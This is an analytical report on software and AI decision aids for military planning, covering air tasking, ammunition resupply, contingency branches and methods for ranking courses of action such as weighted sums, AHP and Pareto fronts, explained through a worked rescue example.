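| 2. Target development | 60 to 36 | Prioritised target list | Keep one current list in place of many spreadsheets |
| 3. Weaponeering and allocation | 48 to 18 | Master air attack plan | Show which weapons, aircraft and crews are available; draft the schedule |
| 4. Order production | 18 to 12 | Air tasking order, with special instructions and airspace rules | Fill in call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling details |
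| 5. Execution | The 24-hour flying day | The flights themselves | Not examined; tools exist |
| 6. Assessment | During and after | Damage reports for the next cycle | Not examined; tools exist |

Most of the difficulty is in stage 3. Weaponeering means choosing a weapon that will do the desired damage to a particular target. Planners then turn to allocation, matching the weapon to an aircraft, the aircraft to a crew, and the whole mission to escorts, jamming aircraft and tankers. Often they can't give every target its best match and have to start again. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software could do weaponeering reliably, but consider allocation an ideal task for it.

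The target list closes 36 hours before the flying day. Adding a target after that means taking an aircraft from another mission, which forces further changes throughout the plan. Commanders keep a few aircraft on alert for surprises, but not enough to cope when dozens of known targets suddenly become urgent. This repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to a firsthand account. The 72-hour timeline dates from the Vietnam War.

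They estimate that software could draft the allocation in minutes and that, with human review, the step might take a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18. Nobody has measured this, because the tool does not exist. The estimate rests largely on comparisons with parcel delivery and with Maven, which a team of 20 used in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003, although a good deal besides AI changed in those nineteen years. In RAND's small air-planning test, a solver needed ten hours to get within 2 per cent of the best plan for 20 aircraft. This suggests that drafting an allocation in minutes will mean accepting a good plan rather than the best one, which would be fine for most purposes.

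### Keeping the guns supplied

Maven lets artillery units find and engage targets faster, so they also run out of ammunition faster. The second case study describes how the Army resupplies them and what an extended version of Maven might add:

1. Planners forecast how much ammunition the units will need. Maven already holds the current and planned targets, which are the main input.
2. Units report what they have and what they expect to use over the next 24 to 72 hours. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. An Army software team is working on a digital replacement, which could feed Maven directly.
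3. Logistics staff check the reports, find out what the depots hold and write an order. If Maven also tracked depots and transport units, it could keep a draft order permanently up to date for a commander to approve.
4. Staff plan the deliveries, which requires knowing which trucks, drivers and roads are usable and whose area the convoy will cross. Software with a live map of routes and threats could propose a schedule.

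This tool does not exist either, although Army engineers are developing parts of the route map. The case for building it seems stronger than for the air tasking cycle, since Maven already covers the first step and much of the rest is bookkeeping. But a better schedule doesn't increase the supply of shells, so when two batteries need the last truckload, the staff faces the helicopter problem again and has to ask what each battery could do without that load.

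### What delivery firms have that headquarters lack

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that both problems are mathematically the same as scheduling parcel deliveries, with bases as warehouses, targets as addresses and aircraft as vans. FedEx, UPS and Amazon assign deliveries to vehicles every day, track them in nearly real time, and reschedule when an urgent package arrives.

The comparison with delivery firms has a formal basis. *Heterogeneous Multi-robot Task Allocation for Long-Endurance Missions in Dynamic Scenarios* (2024) shows that the problem of allocating tasks to a mixed team of robots includes the firms' problem as a special case. If every robot has unlimited battery power and can do every task, and each task needs only one robot and has no pressing deadline, the allocation problem becomes the multi-depot vehicle routing problem. That problem is NP-hard, so the general one is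 too. It is encouraging that delivery firms evidently manage despite this difficulty.

But the military problem is larger and lacks the simplifications of commercial delivery. Several aircraft may have to arrive together, and a weapon that reaches its target may still not have the intended effect. The paper acknowledges that UPS doesn't deliver off-road or under attack. Commercial methods are a sensible starting point, but calling the two problems "the same" is too strong.

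Their more important comparison concerns data. A delivery firm keeps one continuously updated record of its packages, warehouses, vehicles and staff. The equivalent US military data is scattered among squadrons, depots and other units. In one of their examples, a target requires four long-range missiles, and the software finds two available pilots and two aircraft that can carry two missiles each. Unless the software also has the pilots' qualifications, someone still has to call the squadron to ask whether the pilots are qualified to fire that missile.

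Getting such data was the main obstacle in both case studies. A Pentagon review called for better data sharing twenty years ago. Since then the services have become much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of their own units, but not information about the state of their trucks, ammunition and crews. The people who hold it worry that others will misread it or find mistakes in it, a concern the two authors consider reasonable. In January 2026 the defence secretary ordered every part of the department to publish catalogues of its data. The success of that order will probably matter more than which algorithm the planners choose.

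Bad data would be especially harmful in an allocation tool, because a wrong fuel figure for the boat could send the helicopter to the wrong task and harm the patient as well as the crew.

### A pairing assistant for air planners

The Intelligent Pairing Assistant dealt with a much smaller part of the air plan. Planners receive collection requests, such as photographing a place between certain hours. They can launch an aircraft for this, but diverting one that will already be nearby is often cheaper, and hurried planners overlook these chances. Ludwig, Presnell and colleagues describe the assistant in *Deploying an Intelligent Pairing Assistant for Air Operation Centers* as an add-on to the planning software already in use.

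For each request, the assistant examined every planned mission. If an aircraft was due to fly from A to B, the assistant calculated the route from A to the collection point and on to B, and checked whether the aircraft would arrive in time. It then showed the extra minutes and distance and whether the fuel would last. By default it sorted the missions by sensor, then fuel, then added minutes, but planners could re-sort the table because experts disagreed about what made a good match. The calculations were IF-THEN rules that copied planners' methods, and planners could point at a cell to see the reasoning behind it.

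The added minutes are a simple measure of opportunity cost, which planners could see before they committed the aircraft. But the assistant ranked missions for one request at a time, so two requests could have the same aircraft at the top of their lists. The published design includes no method for deciding which request should get it.

By early 2013, midway through development, three experts had tried the assistant. All worked for the company that made the planning software, and two had helped evaluate the prototype. They found the assistant slow and its question-mark symbols confusing, and they wanted fewer columns and only the best few suggestions. They also asked the developers to remove the sensor column, partly because the Air Force's databases didn't record sensors reliably, and the assistant lost one of its main criteria as a result.

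The developers made the changes and submitted the assistant to a larger test at Langley Air Force Base, where planners said it reduced the time they needed to find suitable missions. Ludwig and colleagues do not report timings or compare the resulting plans, so the test shows that users liked the tool but not how much it helped. They expected it to be included in the next release of the planning software. In 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco listed it among seven Air Force planning tools and believed that only one of them, a cloud-based suite called KRADOS, was running in operations centres with live data.

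### A design for a carrier group

A ship can defend against aircraft, hunt submarines and strike targets ashore, but not always from the same place. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Multi-Mission Resource Allocation Tactical Decision Aid* (Ghigliotti, Sprinkle and Tesch, 2022), a Naval Postgraduate School project, presents a design for a system that divides such assets among simultaneous missions. Its inputs are the state of friendly and enemy forces, the weather, the commander's intent and the results of simulated battles. It would return several possible allocations, each with a statistical confidence and a risk assessment, and a person would choose among them.

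The system would run at the start and again when a new mission arises, priorities change, assets run low or are lost, or a mission becomes impossible. In the most complex of the three scenarios, anti-ship missiles damage a cruiser in an aircraft carrier's group. The nearest destroyer has only one working helicopter, another destroyer is short of fuel, and the second cruiser is hours away. A submarine on a surveillance mission may be close to the attacker. The system would send the nearest destroyer, the supply ship and some of the carrier's aircraft to help, move the second cruiser to protect them, and have the other destroyer and the submarine look for the attacker.

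The answer is plausible, but the three students wrote it themselves. They treated the AI as a "black box" and built no software, so the scenario illustrates what such a system should do but doesn't test whether one could do it. The project is more useful as a specification. The students identified repositioning time as a constraint that varies enormously between ships, vehicles and aircraft, and asked for a display of the factors that most influenced each allocation. They left open how to weigh a ship captain's priorities against the group commander's.

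Ghigliotti and colleagues also caution against reallocating too readily. A fast system could recommend a new best assignment every few minutes, and a boat that turned around each time would reach neither the crew nor the hospital. They propose replanning only when a change is large enough to affect the commander's intent, but they leave the size of that threshold to future research. One way to set it would be to weigh the value of the new task against the time already spent and the distance still to cover, and to turn the boat back only if the new task is worth more.

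## Building in contingency plans

Before a rescue boat sails, a headquarters can decide what would make the boat turn back and what would make a helicopter take over. Planners write such decisions down as branches and sequels. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) sums up branches as "what if?" and sequels as "what's next?" Sending the helicopter because the boat has broken down would be a branch, and moving the rescued crew to a hospital would be a sequel. Either may also be needed because things have gone better than expected.

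A decision point is an event, fixed in time or space, at which the commander expects to make a decision. NATO suggests a matrix that links each decision to what the staff must know about enemy and friendly forces, and to the earliest and latest time for deciding. In its example, the commander should order a move to an alternate supply base if the threat of a ground attack has degraded the main base for over two weeks, the alternate base is ready, the host country can guard it, and the commander has the authority. The example gives no latest time for deciding, although an order to move would be of little use once the main base has fallen.

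### Why staffs settle for one plan

The usual explanation is lack of time. According to The Company Leader's *Commander's Decisions* (2020), constant contact with a live opponent and long supply lines at the US Army's National Training Center leave so little time for planning that many commanders give the staff only one course of action to work on. An Army handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, also reports that units short of time often omit steps.

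A staff that develops only one course of action can still plan several branches for it, and could use the time it saves to write them. *Planning* (Pitts, 2025) gives some reasons why this seldom happens. Pitts, a retired colonel, observed staffs in training that had usually just formed and were going through the process for the first or second time. They war-gamed in the middle of the night and soon answered every turn with "no change". Their intelligence officers briefed the enemy's plan as if it were known, so everyone else planned in detail against something close to a guess.

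In one exercise, the enemy sat unobserved at a battalion's obstacle for twenty minutes, then went around it and broke through in the south. The battalion's commander exclaimed he had known they would do that, but he hadn't told anyone, so the plan had no branch for it. More planning time would not have fixed this. Another battalion wrote its plan for seizing an airfield weeks in advance and still covered the airfield itself with little more than a circle on the map.

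Pitts recommends agreeing on the three to five decisions the commander is most likely to face and writing each in the form "IF one condition AND another, THEN an action." For the rescue, one might be "IF the boat has not reported from the beach by 17:00 AND there is no fog, THEN launch the helicopter." A rule in this form needs little change before a computer can monitor it.

### How software can represent a contingency

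The fullest representation is a tree, in which each action leads to several possible observations and each observation to a further action. Deep Green, a DARPA programme that sought its first bids in 2007, was an ambitious attempt to build one for a brigade. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid* describes the design:

1. The commander sketches options for the brigade, and the system assembles them with options for the other forces.
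2. A fast combat model, named Blitzkrieg, generates many different futures from the combinations and arranges them in a graph.
3. During the operation, a component named Crystal Ball uses incoming reports to update how likely each future is.
4. It prunes the futures that have become very improbable, and asks the commander for new options in those that are becoming likelier.

USC Viterbi's *Beyond Chess* (2008) describes the purpose as noticing that a plan is going awry and having options ready before the commander needs them, though these were aims rather than results. DARPA noted that leaders in the field generally did not want machine-generated courses of action, so people would supply most of the options at first.

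A contingency tree needs a list of possible observations, a way of making each one, and an estimate of how likely each is. The tree grows quickly. With three possible observations at each decision point, six successive points lead to 729 endings and ten lead to 59,049. Pruning unlikely futures keeps the tree small, but those are the futures a staff is least ready for. Adventium Labs, Honeywell and SIFT's *lime Deep Green Seedling* (2007), a study of a planning language for the programme, required the language to express resources as well as uncertain outcomes and limited information. If resources were left out, a branch could rely on a helicopter that had already been sent to the hospital.

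A simpler method tests a fixed plan against many possible futures, as simulations that estimate a chance of success usually do. Designers don't have to specify in advance who will observe what, but they need a simulator and a wide enough range of futures. The results are misleading if that range leaves out the future that occurs. The score also doesn't reflect how easily a plan can be changed, so the boat would score 0.70 whether or not a helicopter was standing by. The designers could write the fallback into the simulation, but that would mean building a small tree.

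Software can also make a new plan whenever the situation changes, rather than prepare contingency plans in advance. When Schubert and colleagues' program for placing battalions is too slow for that, it could show its best answer so far and keep improving it. They leave open whether the program could reuse partial results after a change instead of restarting the search.

Replanning depends on an accurate picture of the present, which may be harder to get than a fast program. Tolk and Kunde (2010), in *Decision Support Systems*, note that a training simulation starts from a known situation. A simulation that advises a commander has to rebuild its starting point from vague, incomplete and contradictory reports each time a new one arrives. If a boat stops reporting, the software must assume either that it has sunk or that its radio has failed, and the two assumptions lead to different plans.

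### What the fallback is worth

The boat alone recovers the crew with a chance of 0.70. Suppose the headquarters learns of half the boat's failures in time to send the helicopter, which then succeeds with a chance of 0.60:

0.70 + (0.30 × 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.79

This is higher than the helicopter's 0.77, which was estimated earlier as if the steps of its rescue were independent. Software that ignored the branches would rank the two plans in the opposite order.

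The 0.60 has to be the helicopter's chance of success given that the boat has failed, because by then it is later in the day and whatever stopped the boat may stop the helicopter too. The plan's lead disappears if the headquarters learns of fewer than 39 per cent of the boat's failures in time. If it learned of all of them, the total chance of success would be 0.88, so a second radio on the boat could improve the plan a good deal.

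The fallback exists only if the headquarters holds the helicopter back. *Considerations for Cross Domain/Mission Resource Allocation and Replanning* (Johnson, Green and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem that tactical decision-makers have to use forces that other missions may need at the same time or later. Here the other mission is the evacuation, which the helicopter would have a 0.75 chance of completing.

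| Use of the helicopter | Crew | Patient | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies the patient at once | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.45 |
| Waits, and the patient cannot | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Waits, and the patient can wait safely | 0.79 | 0.64 | 1.43 |

If the patient cannot wait, holding the helicopter in reserve raises the chance of saving the crew by 0.09 but lowers the chance of evacuating the patient by 0.75. The reserve does slightly worse even in the last row, where waiting does the patient no harm. In 85 cases out of 100, the helicopter doesn't have to follow the boat and flies the patient after the wait. In the other 15, it gives up a 0.75 chance of evacuating the patient for a 0.60 chance of saving the crew. The reserve does better if the helicopter has more than a 0.15 chance of still evacuating the patient after following the boat, or if the commander values the crew more than 1.25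 times as highly as the patient.

If there were no patient, sending both craft at once would be better than either plan, with a 0.93 probability of success if their failures are independent. A reserve is most useful when the force probably won't need it as a backup and has another use for it later.

### Choosing when nobody trusts the probabilities

All these totals are averages, so they are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. The next table breaks the same estimates down into three possible afternoons, again using invented figures, and covers only the crew.

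| | Clear, no patrol | Patrol near the beach | Fog | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this future | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | | |
| Helicopter | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Boat | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Boat, with the helicopter in reserve | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.18 |

Regret is how far a plan falls short of the best available plan for the future that occurs. In fog, the helicopter achieves nothing and the boat achieves 0.70, so the helicopter's regret is 0.70. Under the minimax regret rule, planners choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Of these two, that is the boat, although the helicopter has the better average.

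The rule ignores how likely each future is. It would still choose the boat if fog came on only one afternoon in a thousand, which seems far too cautious. But two officers' guess at a probability can be wrong by a factor of three, and a hostile patrol may go wherever the staff thinks it least likely to be. The rule is more attractive when the threat is an opponent than when it is the weather, because the staff can check how accurate past weather forecasts were.

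In robust decision making, which RAND researchers developed for long-term policy, analysts test each plan against many possible futures instead of choosing one set of probabilities. They look for the conditions in which the plan fails, then try to repair it. In the table, the boat's average stays at 0.70 however likely fog is, while the helicopter's falls as fog becomes more likely. The two are equal when the chance of fog is about 18 in 100. A commander then only has to judge whether fog is more or less likely than that, which is easier than trusting an estimate of exactly 10 in 100.

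Holding the helicopter in reserve is a repair of this kind, and it has a better average outcome and lower regret than either simpler plan. With a reserve, the choice of decision rule matters much less. The headquarters still has to find the helicopter, and it needs a second plan different enough from the first that the same problem would not stop both.

### What a recommendation should show

An entry that reads "boat, 0.79" hides the fact that the figure depends on a second craft and on somebody watching the clock. A fuller entry would look something like this:

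| Item | Boat, with the helicopter as fallback |
|---|---|
| Chance of recovering the crew | 0.70 without the fallback, 0.79 with it |
| Trigger | The boat reports trouble, or has sent no report from the beach by 17:00; and there is no fog |
| Latest time to switch | 17:15 |
| Forces reserved | The helicopter, its crew and its fuel, until 17:15 |
| What the switch gives up | A 0.75 chance of evacuating the patient, unless the helicopter can do so afterwards |

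The helicopter needs 15 minutes to start, 40 to fly to the beach and 20 to lift the crew aboard. Darkness falls at 18:30, so the latest time to start the helicopter is 17:15. Software can recalculate this time whenever the wind changes or the helicopter moves. If the boat has not needed the helicopter by then, the hospital can have it. A plan that leaves out the latest time could keep the helicopter idle all evening.

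Choosing the trigger requires more judgement. Pitts offers three triggers for bringing more ammunition to a mortar platoon: the lead company crosses a certain line, two hours pass, or the mortars fire certain targets or report that they are running low. Only the last directly reflects the need for ammunition. A time limit is easy to monitor, but in the rescue it would also launch the helicopter when the boat had picked up the crew but couldn't report it because its radio had failed. If the radio failed on one successful trip in ten, the helicopter would launch in 22 cases out of 100 instead of 15, and on about a third of those 22 flights the boat would already have the crew.

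Writing the trigger down also shows whether the staff agrees on it. Pitts once asked a battalion's intelligence officer, operations officer and executive officer what decisions their commander was likely to face, and got three different answers.

### Whether fast replanning makes branches unnecessary

McDowell and colleagues imagine software that runs throughout an operation, updates its forecasts as the battle develops, and produces branches and sequels as needed. Goecks and Waytowich have shown that a language model can draft a plan in seconds. If that becomes routine, writing branches and sequels in advance would look wasteful, since the staff will never use many of them. Prepared branches also cover only the situations planners anticipated. Pitts quotes the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke's remark that an enemy with three courses open to him usually adopts the fourth.

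Tolk and Kunde take the opposite view. They cite American studies which found that digitised forces could exploit their advantages only if they had contingency plans to switch to. They wrote in about 2000, long before a program could draft a plan in seconds, but part of the argument doesn't depend on how fast plans can be drafted. A new plan cannot bring back a helicopter that has already left for the hospital, or the fuel it has burned. A method that replans only for known tasks, like the weapon-assignment method of Pytlak and colleagues, will leave resources in reserve only by chance.

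Better software might anticipate the later effects of a decision, which could include leaving the coast without a helicopter. *Game Theory and Prescriptive Analytics for Naval Wargaming Battle Management Aids* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2022) proposes a conceptual design for a real-time aid that would consider the second- and third-order effects of each option.

Communications are a harder problem for replanning. McDowell and colleagues illustrate their vision with a fictional major whose communications the enemy has jammed. The software offers two attacks, one cautious and one bolder. All the units will probably have the cautious attack among their top options, but a battalion far to the west probably won't have the bolder one. The bolder attack becomes workable only because another officer gets a message through the jamming. Units that replan separately, from different information,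 can easily produce plans that don't fit together. With a prepared branch, they could all change plans when they received a single code word.

Fast replanning is a good reason to write fewer branches in detail. The staff can work out routes, timings and wording once it knows what has happened, but it has to settle the reserve, the trigger and the latest time to act beforehand, because a helicopter needed for the branch may be somewhere else by then. Permission can also take time to arrange. When Pitts commanded a battalion in training and defeated an enemy regiment's attack, Pitts had no sequel ready, asked on the spot to counterattack into the next corridor, and was refused. Software could have drafted that counterattack in seconds, but somebody would still have had to approve it.

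## Ranking options by a commander's priorities

The boat with the helicopter in reserve has a slightly higher probability of recovering the crew than the helicopter alone (0.79 against 0.77). It is slower but puts the rescuers in less danger. A commander who wants the crew out before their injuries get worse might choose the helicopter, while one more worried about losing the rescuers too might choose the boat. To rank plans for either commander, software needs a list of factors to score and an estimate of how much each matters to that commander.

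### What systems score

ARAKNID, the planning system that fills in templates, ranks its finished plans on six factors defined in *Recommender System Metaheuristic for Optimizing Decision-Making Computation*. Park, Shim and Kim name three factors for the South Korean architecture they proposed in April 2026. Maathuis's *Multi-Agent System for Courses of Action Comparison in Military Operations* ranks three cyber operations on six criteria.

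| What the factor covers | ARAKNID | South Korean architecture | Cyber operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the aim | Goal achievement: the chance of having the requested effect | Probability of success | – |
| Losses | Risk: likely losses of friendly forces | Expected damage | – |
| Time | Timeliness: how closely the plan meets its time limits | – | – |
| Other missions | Opportunity cost: the effect on reserves | – | – |
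| Civilians | Collateral damage | – | Proportionality |
| Rules | Constraint violations that need a waiver | – | – |
| Quality of the estimate | – | Reliability | – |
| Character of the plan | – | – | Simplicity, manoeuvre, security, surprise, stealth |

ARAKNID's list is the most complete, but some of its factors overlap. Overriding a lower-priority mission counts as a constraint violation, and committing the aircraft also reduces the reserve. Taking the helicopter from the hospital's patient could therefore lower a plan's score twice. Speed and success also overlap, since the usual reason to reach a stranded crew quickly is to find them alive.

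The cyber criteria mostly describe a plan's characteristics rather than its results. A simple, stealthy plan that fails could score well on five of the six. Only the South Korean list includes a factor for how reliable the estimates are. This is useful to know but hard to add to a total score, because an unreliable estimate may just as easily be too low as too high. The South Korean architecture records hospitals and heritage sites when it maps the battlefield, but the three criteria it names for the final comparison do not include harm to civilians.

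### Two commanders and one rescue

The simplest way to combine factors is a weighted sum. If *s*ₖ is a plan's score on factor *k* and *w*ₖ is the weight of that factor, with the weights adding up to 1, then

total = Σₖ *w*ₖ *s*ₖ

Suppose the staff scores both rescue plans from 0 to 1 on success, speed and the rescuers' safety, where 1 is best. A hurried commander gives success a weight of 0.5, speed 0.4 and safety 0.1. A cautious commander also gives success 0.5, but gives speed 0.1 and safety 0.4. These weights are invented, as are the scores for speed and safety.

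| | Helicopter | Boat with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Speed | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Rescuers' safety | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Total, hurried commander** | 0.785 | 0.675 |
| **Total, cautious commander** | 0.635 | 0.765 |

Each commander has a clear first choice, but the two choices differ. With half the weight on success, the helicopter ranks first whenever speed has a weight above about 0.26. That threshold is more useful to a staff than either total because the commander can judge whether speed matters more than safety here without arguing about decimals.

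Commanders who set weights also accept trades they may not have noticed. The helicopter leads by 0.4 on speed, which is worth 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 points under the hurried commander's weights. A drop of 0.32 in the chance of success would cancel that out (0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16). The hurried commander has in effect agreed to abandon the crew in 32 more cases out of 100 to arrive sooner. Few commanders would accept that trade if they heard it in those words, so it would be a good idea to tell them before running the ranking.

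### ARAKNID's other three measures

ARAKNID's developers call the weighted sum the *preference* measure. Their recommender combines it with three others, named optimality, diversity and feedback.

*Optimality* uses the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every factor and better on at least one:

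*a* dominates *b* if *a*ₖ ≥ *b*ₖ for every *k*, and *a*ₖ > *b*ₖ for at least one *k*

The front consists of the plans that no other plan dominates, and the recommender compares rankings by how much of the front they cover. Both rescue plans are on it. Sending the boat with no reserve scores 0.70, 0.5 and 0.8, and is dominated because the boat with a fallback matches it on speed and safety and beats it on success. Whether a plan is dominated always depends on which factors are listed. If the staff added opportunity cost as a fourth factor, the boat alone would return to the front, since it leaves the helicopter free for the patient.

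The front also contains plans that a weighted sum can never choose. Suppose the boat takes the crew to a safe beach and the helicopter collects them there, with scores of 0.78, 0.68 and 0.58. Neither of the other two plans dominates this compromise, but their average scores are 0.78, 0.70 and 0.60, which are at least as good on every criterion. Under any weights, one of those two plans must do at least as well as their average, so the compromise never comes first, even for a commander who would be happy with a plan that has no serious weakness.

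*Diversity* keeps the shortlist from filling up with near-copies. It uses two kinds of distance. For numerical scores it takes the Euclidean distance,

*d*(*a*, *b*) = √Σₖ (*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ)²

and for descriptive features, such as the domain or the type of craft, it takes the Hamming distance, which is the number of features that differ. The recommender starts from one highly ranked plan, the "linchpin", and looks for a set in which the closest plans are as far apart as possible.

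A second helicopter route with scores of 0.76, 0.88 and 0.42 shows why the diversity measure is needed. The hurried commander's weights give it 0.774, well ahead of the boat, so a shortlist of the top two scores would contain two nearly identical helicopter routes. The two routes are only 0.03 apart, while the boat is 0.57 from the first route. With the first route as the linchpin, the diversity measure would add the boat instead. The measure is a rough numerical version of the Army's rule that courses of action must be distinguishable.

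*Feedback* is a prediction of how the user would rate a plan. It comes from a neural-network version of collaborative filtering.

To combine the four measures, the developers check how close a list is to being sorted on each one. A list of ten plans contains 45 pairs, and every pair in the wrong order counts against it. A second set of weights then determines how much each measure matters. In the full test, preference and feedback had a weight of 22 per cent each, so the commander's stated priorities had a fairly small influence on the order. A commander who sets the weights for speed and safety should also be told about this second set.

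### Asking for the weights

ARAKNID's users can enter their priorities by hand, or the system can set them based on the type of request. In the article's example, the system gives timeliness more weight than risk for a rescue. With half the weight on success, almost any such setting would rank the helicopter first, so the cautious commander would get the same ranking as the hurried one unless they entered their own priorities.

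People find it hard to produce weights from nothing, and the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) asks them something easier. As *Boosting the Learning for Ranking Patterns* (2026) describes it, the user compares the criteria two at a time, and the answers fill a matrix **A** in which the entry *a*ᵢⱼ is the importance of criterion *i* relative to criterion *j*. Suppose a commander considers success twice as important as speed and five times as important as safety, and speed four times as important as safety:

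| | Success | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Speed | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
| Safety | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1 |

The weights *w* solve **A***w* = λ*w*, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix **A**, and are scaled to add up to 1. Here they are 0.57, 0.33 and 0.10, and the helicopter ranks first, scoring 0.78 to 0.69.

These answers are slightly inconsistent. If success is twice as important as speed, and speed is four times as important as safety, success should be eight times as important as safety. AHP measures the inconsistency using λ, which would be exactly 3 if the three criteria were perfectly consistent. Here it is 3.02, well within the usual tolerance. If the gap were larger, the staff would need to ask the commander again. This check isn't possible when a commander simply announces three weights. But AHP requires more questions, since three criteria need three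 comparisons and ARAKNID's six factors would need fifteen.

The fuzzy version of AHP, which Maathuis uses, lets people answer in words. It works like this:

1. Each adviser compares the criteria in phrases such as "more important" or "equally important".
2. The software turns each phrase into a low, a likely and a high value. "More important" might become 2, 3 and 4, and "equally important" might become 1, 1 and 1.
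3. It averages the advisers' values. If two advisers chose "more important" and one chose "equally important", the result is about 1.67, 2.33 and 3.
4. It calculates fuzzy weights, checks that the judgements are consistent, and reduces each weight to a single number.
5. It multiplies the weights by each plan's scores and adds up the results.

In the test case, a coalition wants to stop terrorists from attacking a cargo ship that carries chemical agents. A military, a technical and a legal adviser compared three cyber operations. Disabling the fuel pumps at the terrorists' port ranked first, with 41.8 per cent of the total preference, followed by diverting their ship with false navigation signals (35.3 per cent) and cutting the port's power (22.9 per cent). Small changes in the advisers' judgements did not alter the ranking.

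Letting people say "more important" is easier for them than requiring an exact number such as 3, and the range of values reflects how vague their judgments are. But the method discards that range in step 4, just before anyone sees a ranking. Averaging also hides disagreement among the advisers, which may be what the commander most needs to know. The paper says the system makes evaluations more accurate, but the test had no outcome or independent verdict to compare them with.

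### The same weights, a different winner

Before adding scores, software often rescales each factor so that the best plan on the list gets 1 and the worst gets 0. In the rescue example, the helicopter then gets 0 for success, 1 for speed and 0 for safety, while the boat gets 1, 0 and 1. The boat's lead of two percentage points in the chance of success has become the largest difference the scale allows. With the hurried commander's weights, the helicopter now scores 0.4 and the boat 0.6, so the ranking has reversed although neither the facts nor the weights have changed.

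Adding a hopeless plan can reverse the ranking again. Suppose the staff includes an overland party with a 0.20 chance of success, the same speed as the boat and the same safety score as the helicopter. It is last or tied for last on every factor, but it widens the scale for success. The helicopter's 0.77 chance of success now converts to 0.97, and its total rises to 0.88 while the boat's stays at 0.6. Staffs are known to pad their lists with throwaway options, and doing so could unintentionally change which of the serious options wins.

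*On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces the study of rank reversals to Belton and Gear, who showed that adding a dominated or nearly identical option can reorder the original ones in AHP. Later researchers found other causes, including inconsistent comparisons and the way the method combines benefits with costs. Maathuis says fuzzy AHP deals with the problem. That seems too hopeful, because the rank reversal paper also cites work by Arbel and Vargas in which reversals still occurred when people gave ranges instead of exact ratios.

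The practical solution is to fix both ends of every scale before anyone scores a plan. If the staff agrees that 0 for speed means arriving after dark and 1 means arriving within the hour, adding another plan later won't change those endpoints. The Army's requirement that each criterion have a unit and a benchmark is already a step toward this. The weights then have to refer to those scales, because a weight of 0.4 for speed can't be interpreted without knowing how many minutes the scale covers.

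### Learning priorities from past choices

A system that learned from a commander's earlier decisions would make these questions unnecessary. ARAKNID's feedback measure is meant to do this, based on users' choices and the results of simulations and real missions.

The feedback model's developers tested it on up to 29,160 combinations of users, requests and plans, using randomised data instead of real commanders' choices. Such a test can therefore show that the software runs, how long it takes and how well it handles a larger table, but not whether the model would predict what a commander wants.

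The model defines a user by role (commander, officer or analyst), one of five priority levels and one of four kinds of request, which makes 60 "users" in all. The hurried and the cautious commander would count as the same user if each asked for a rescue at priority 2. The feedback measure would give them identical predictions, and only the weights they entered could distinguish them.

A choice reflects what someone believed as well as what they wanted, and more data would not remove this deeper difficulty. Suppose the cautious commander once faced this same rescue and wrongly thought the boat plan had only a 0.50 chance of success. With cautious weights, the boat would have scored 0.62 and the helicopter 0.635, so the commander sent the helicopter. Software that has the boat at 0.79 can fit this decision only by giving speed a high weight. It then treats a mistaken estimate as a preference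 and will recommend the faster plan next time. To avoid this, a headquarters would have to record the estimates the commander saw along with the decision.

Past decisions can also reflect problems that no longer exist. If the previous boat's engine kept failing, officers would have learned to avoid that boat, and a model trained on their decisions would continue to recommend against using the new one.

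### In the Moment

DARPA's In the Moment programme studies people's priorities by giving them invented dilemmas rather than waiting for real decisions. DARPA (2022) announced a plan to present trusted people with difficult scenarios, record how their attributes varied, and see where an algorithm's answers fell within that spread. According to DARPA's *In the Moment*, the current question is whether matching a system to individuals makes them more willing to delegate decisions to it. Delegating goes further than taking advice, but both depend on the system identifying what the person would want.

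The researchers chose medical triage because experts often disagree about it and many cases have no single right answer. DARPA (2023) planned to start with small military units and then move on to mass casualties. Kitware, one of the companies that built the algorithms, reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the second phase started in April 2025 and has extended the work to cybersecurity.

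The method has four parts:

1. A medic answers short dilemmas, each designed to bring out one attribute. One attribute is how far the medic favours saving the most lives over treating the most critical patient.
2. Researchers turn the answers into a profile. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, represent each attribute as a distribution instead of a single number, because people with firm values still vary from case to case.
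3. An algorithm makes triage decisions to fit a profile. In Kitware's version, a language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a simple formula picks the option closest to the target.
4. The medic sees decisions by anonymous decision-makers, some aligned with the medic's profile and some not, and says which to trust or delegate to.

*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) expresses the targets in step 3 as a value between 0 and 1 for each attribute. The language model has to rate an option only once, and the formula can then match those ratings to anybody's targets. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and the person who tried to stop the thief are both hurt, the thief more seriously. Without alignment, the system treats the thief first. When set to value "moral desert", it treats the other person first and cites that person's greater moral merit.

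The difference between choosing the nearest option and using a weighted sum matters outside triage. In a weighted sum, more safety always raises a plan's score. Under a nearest-match rule, a commander whose target for the rescuers' safety is 0.4 would get the helicopter plan at 0.4 rather than an otherwise identical flight at 0.6. The rule suits attributes that nobody wants to maximize, such as a medic's readiness to leave one patient and search for others, but using it for the factors in ARAKNID's list would be a mistake.

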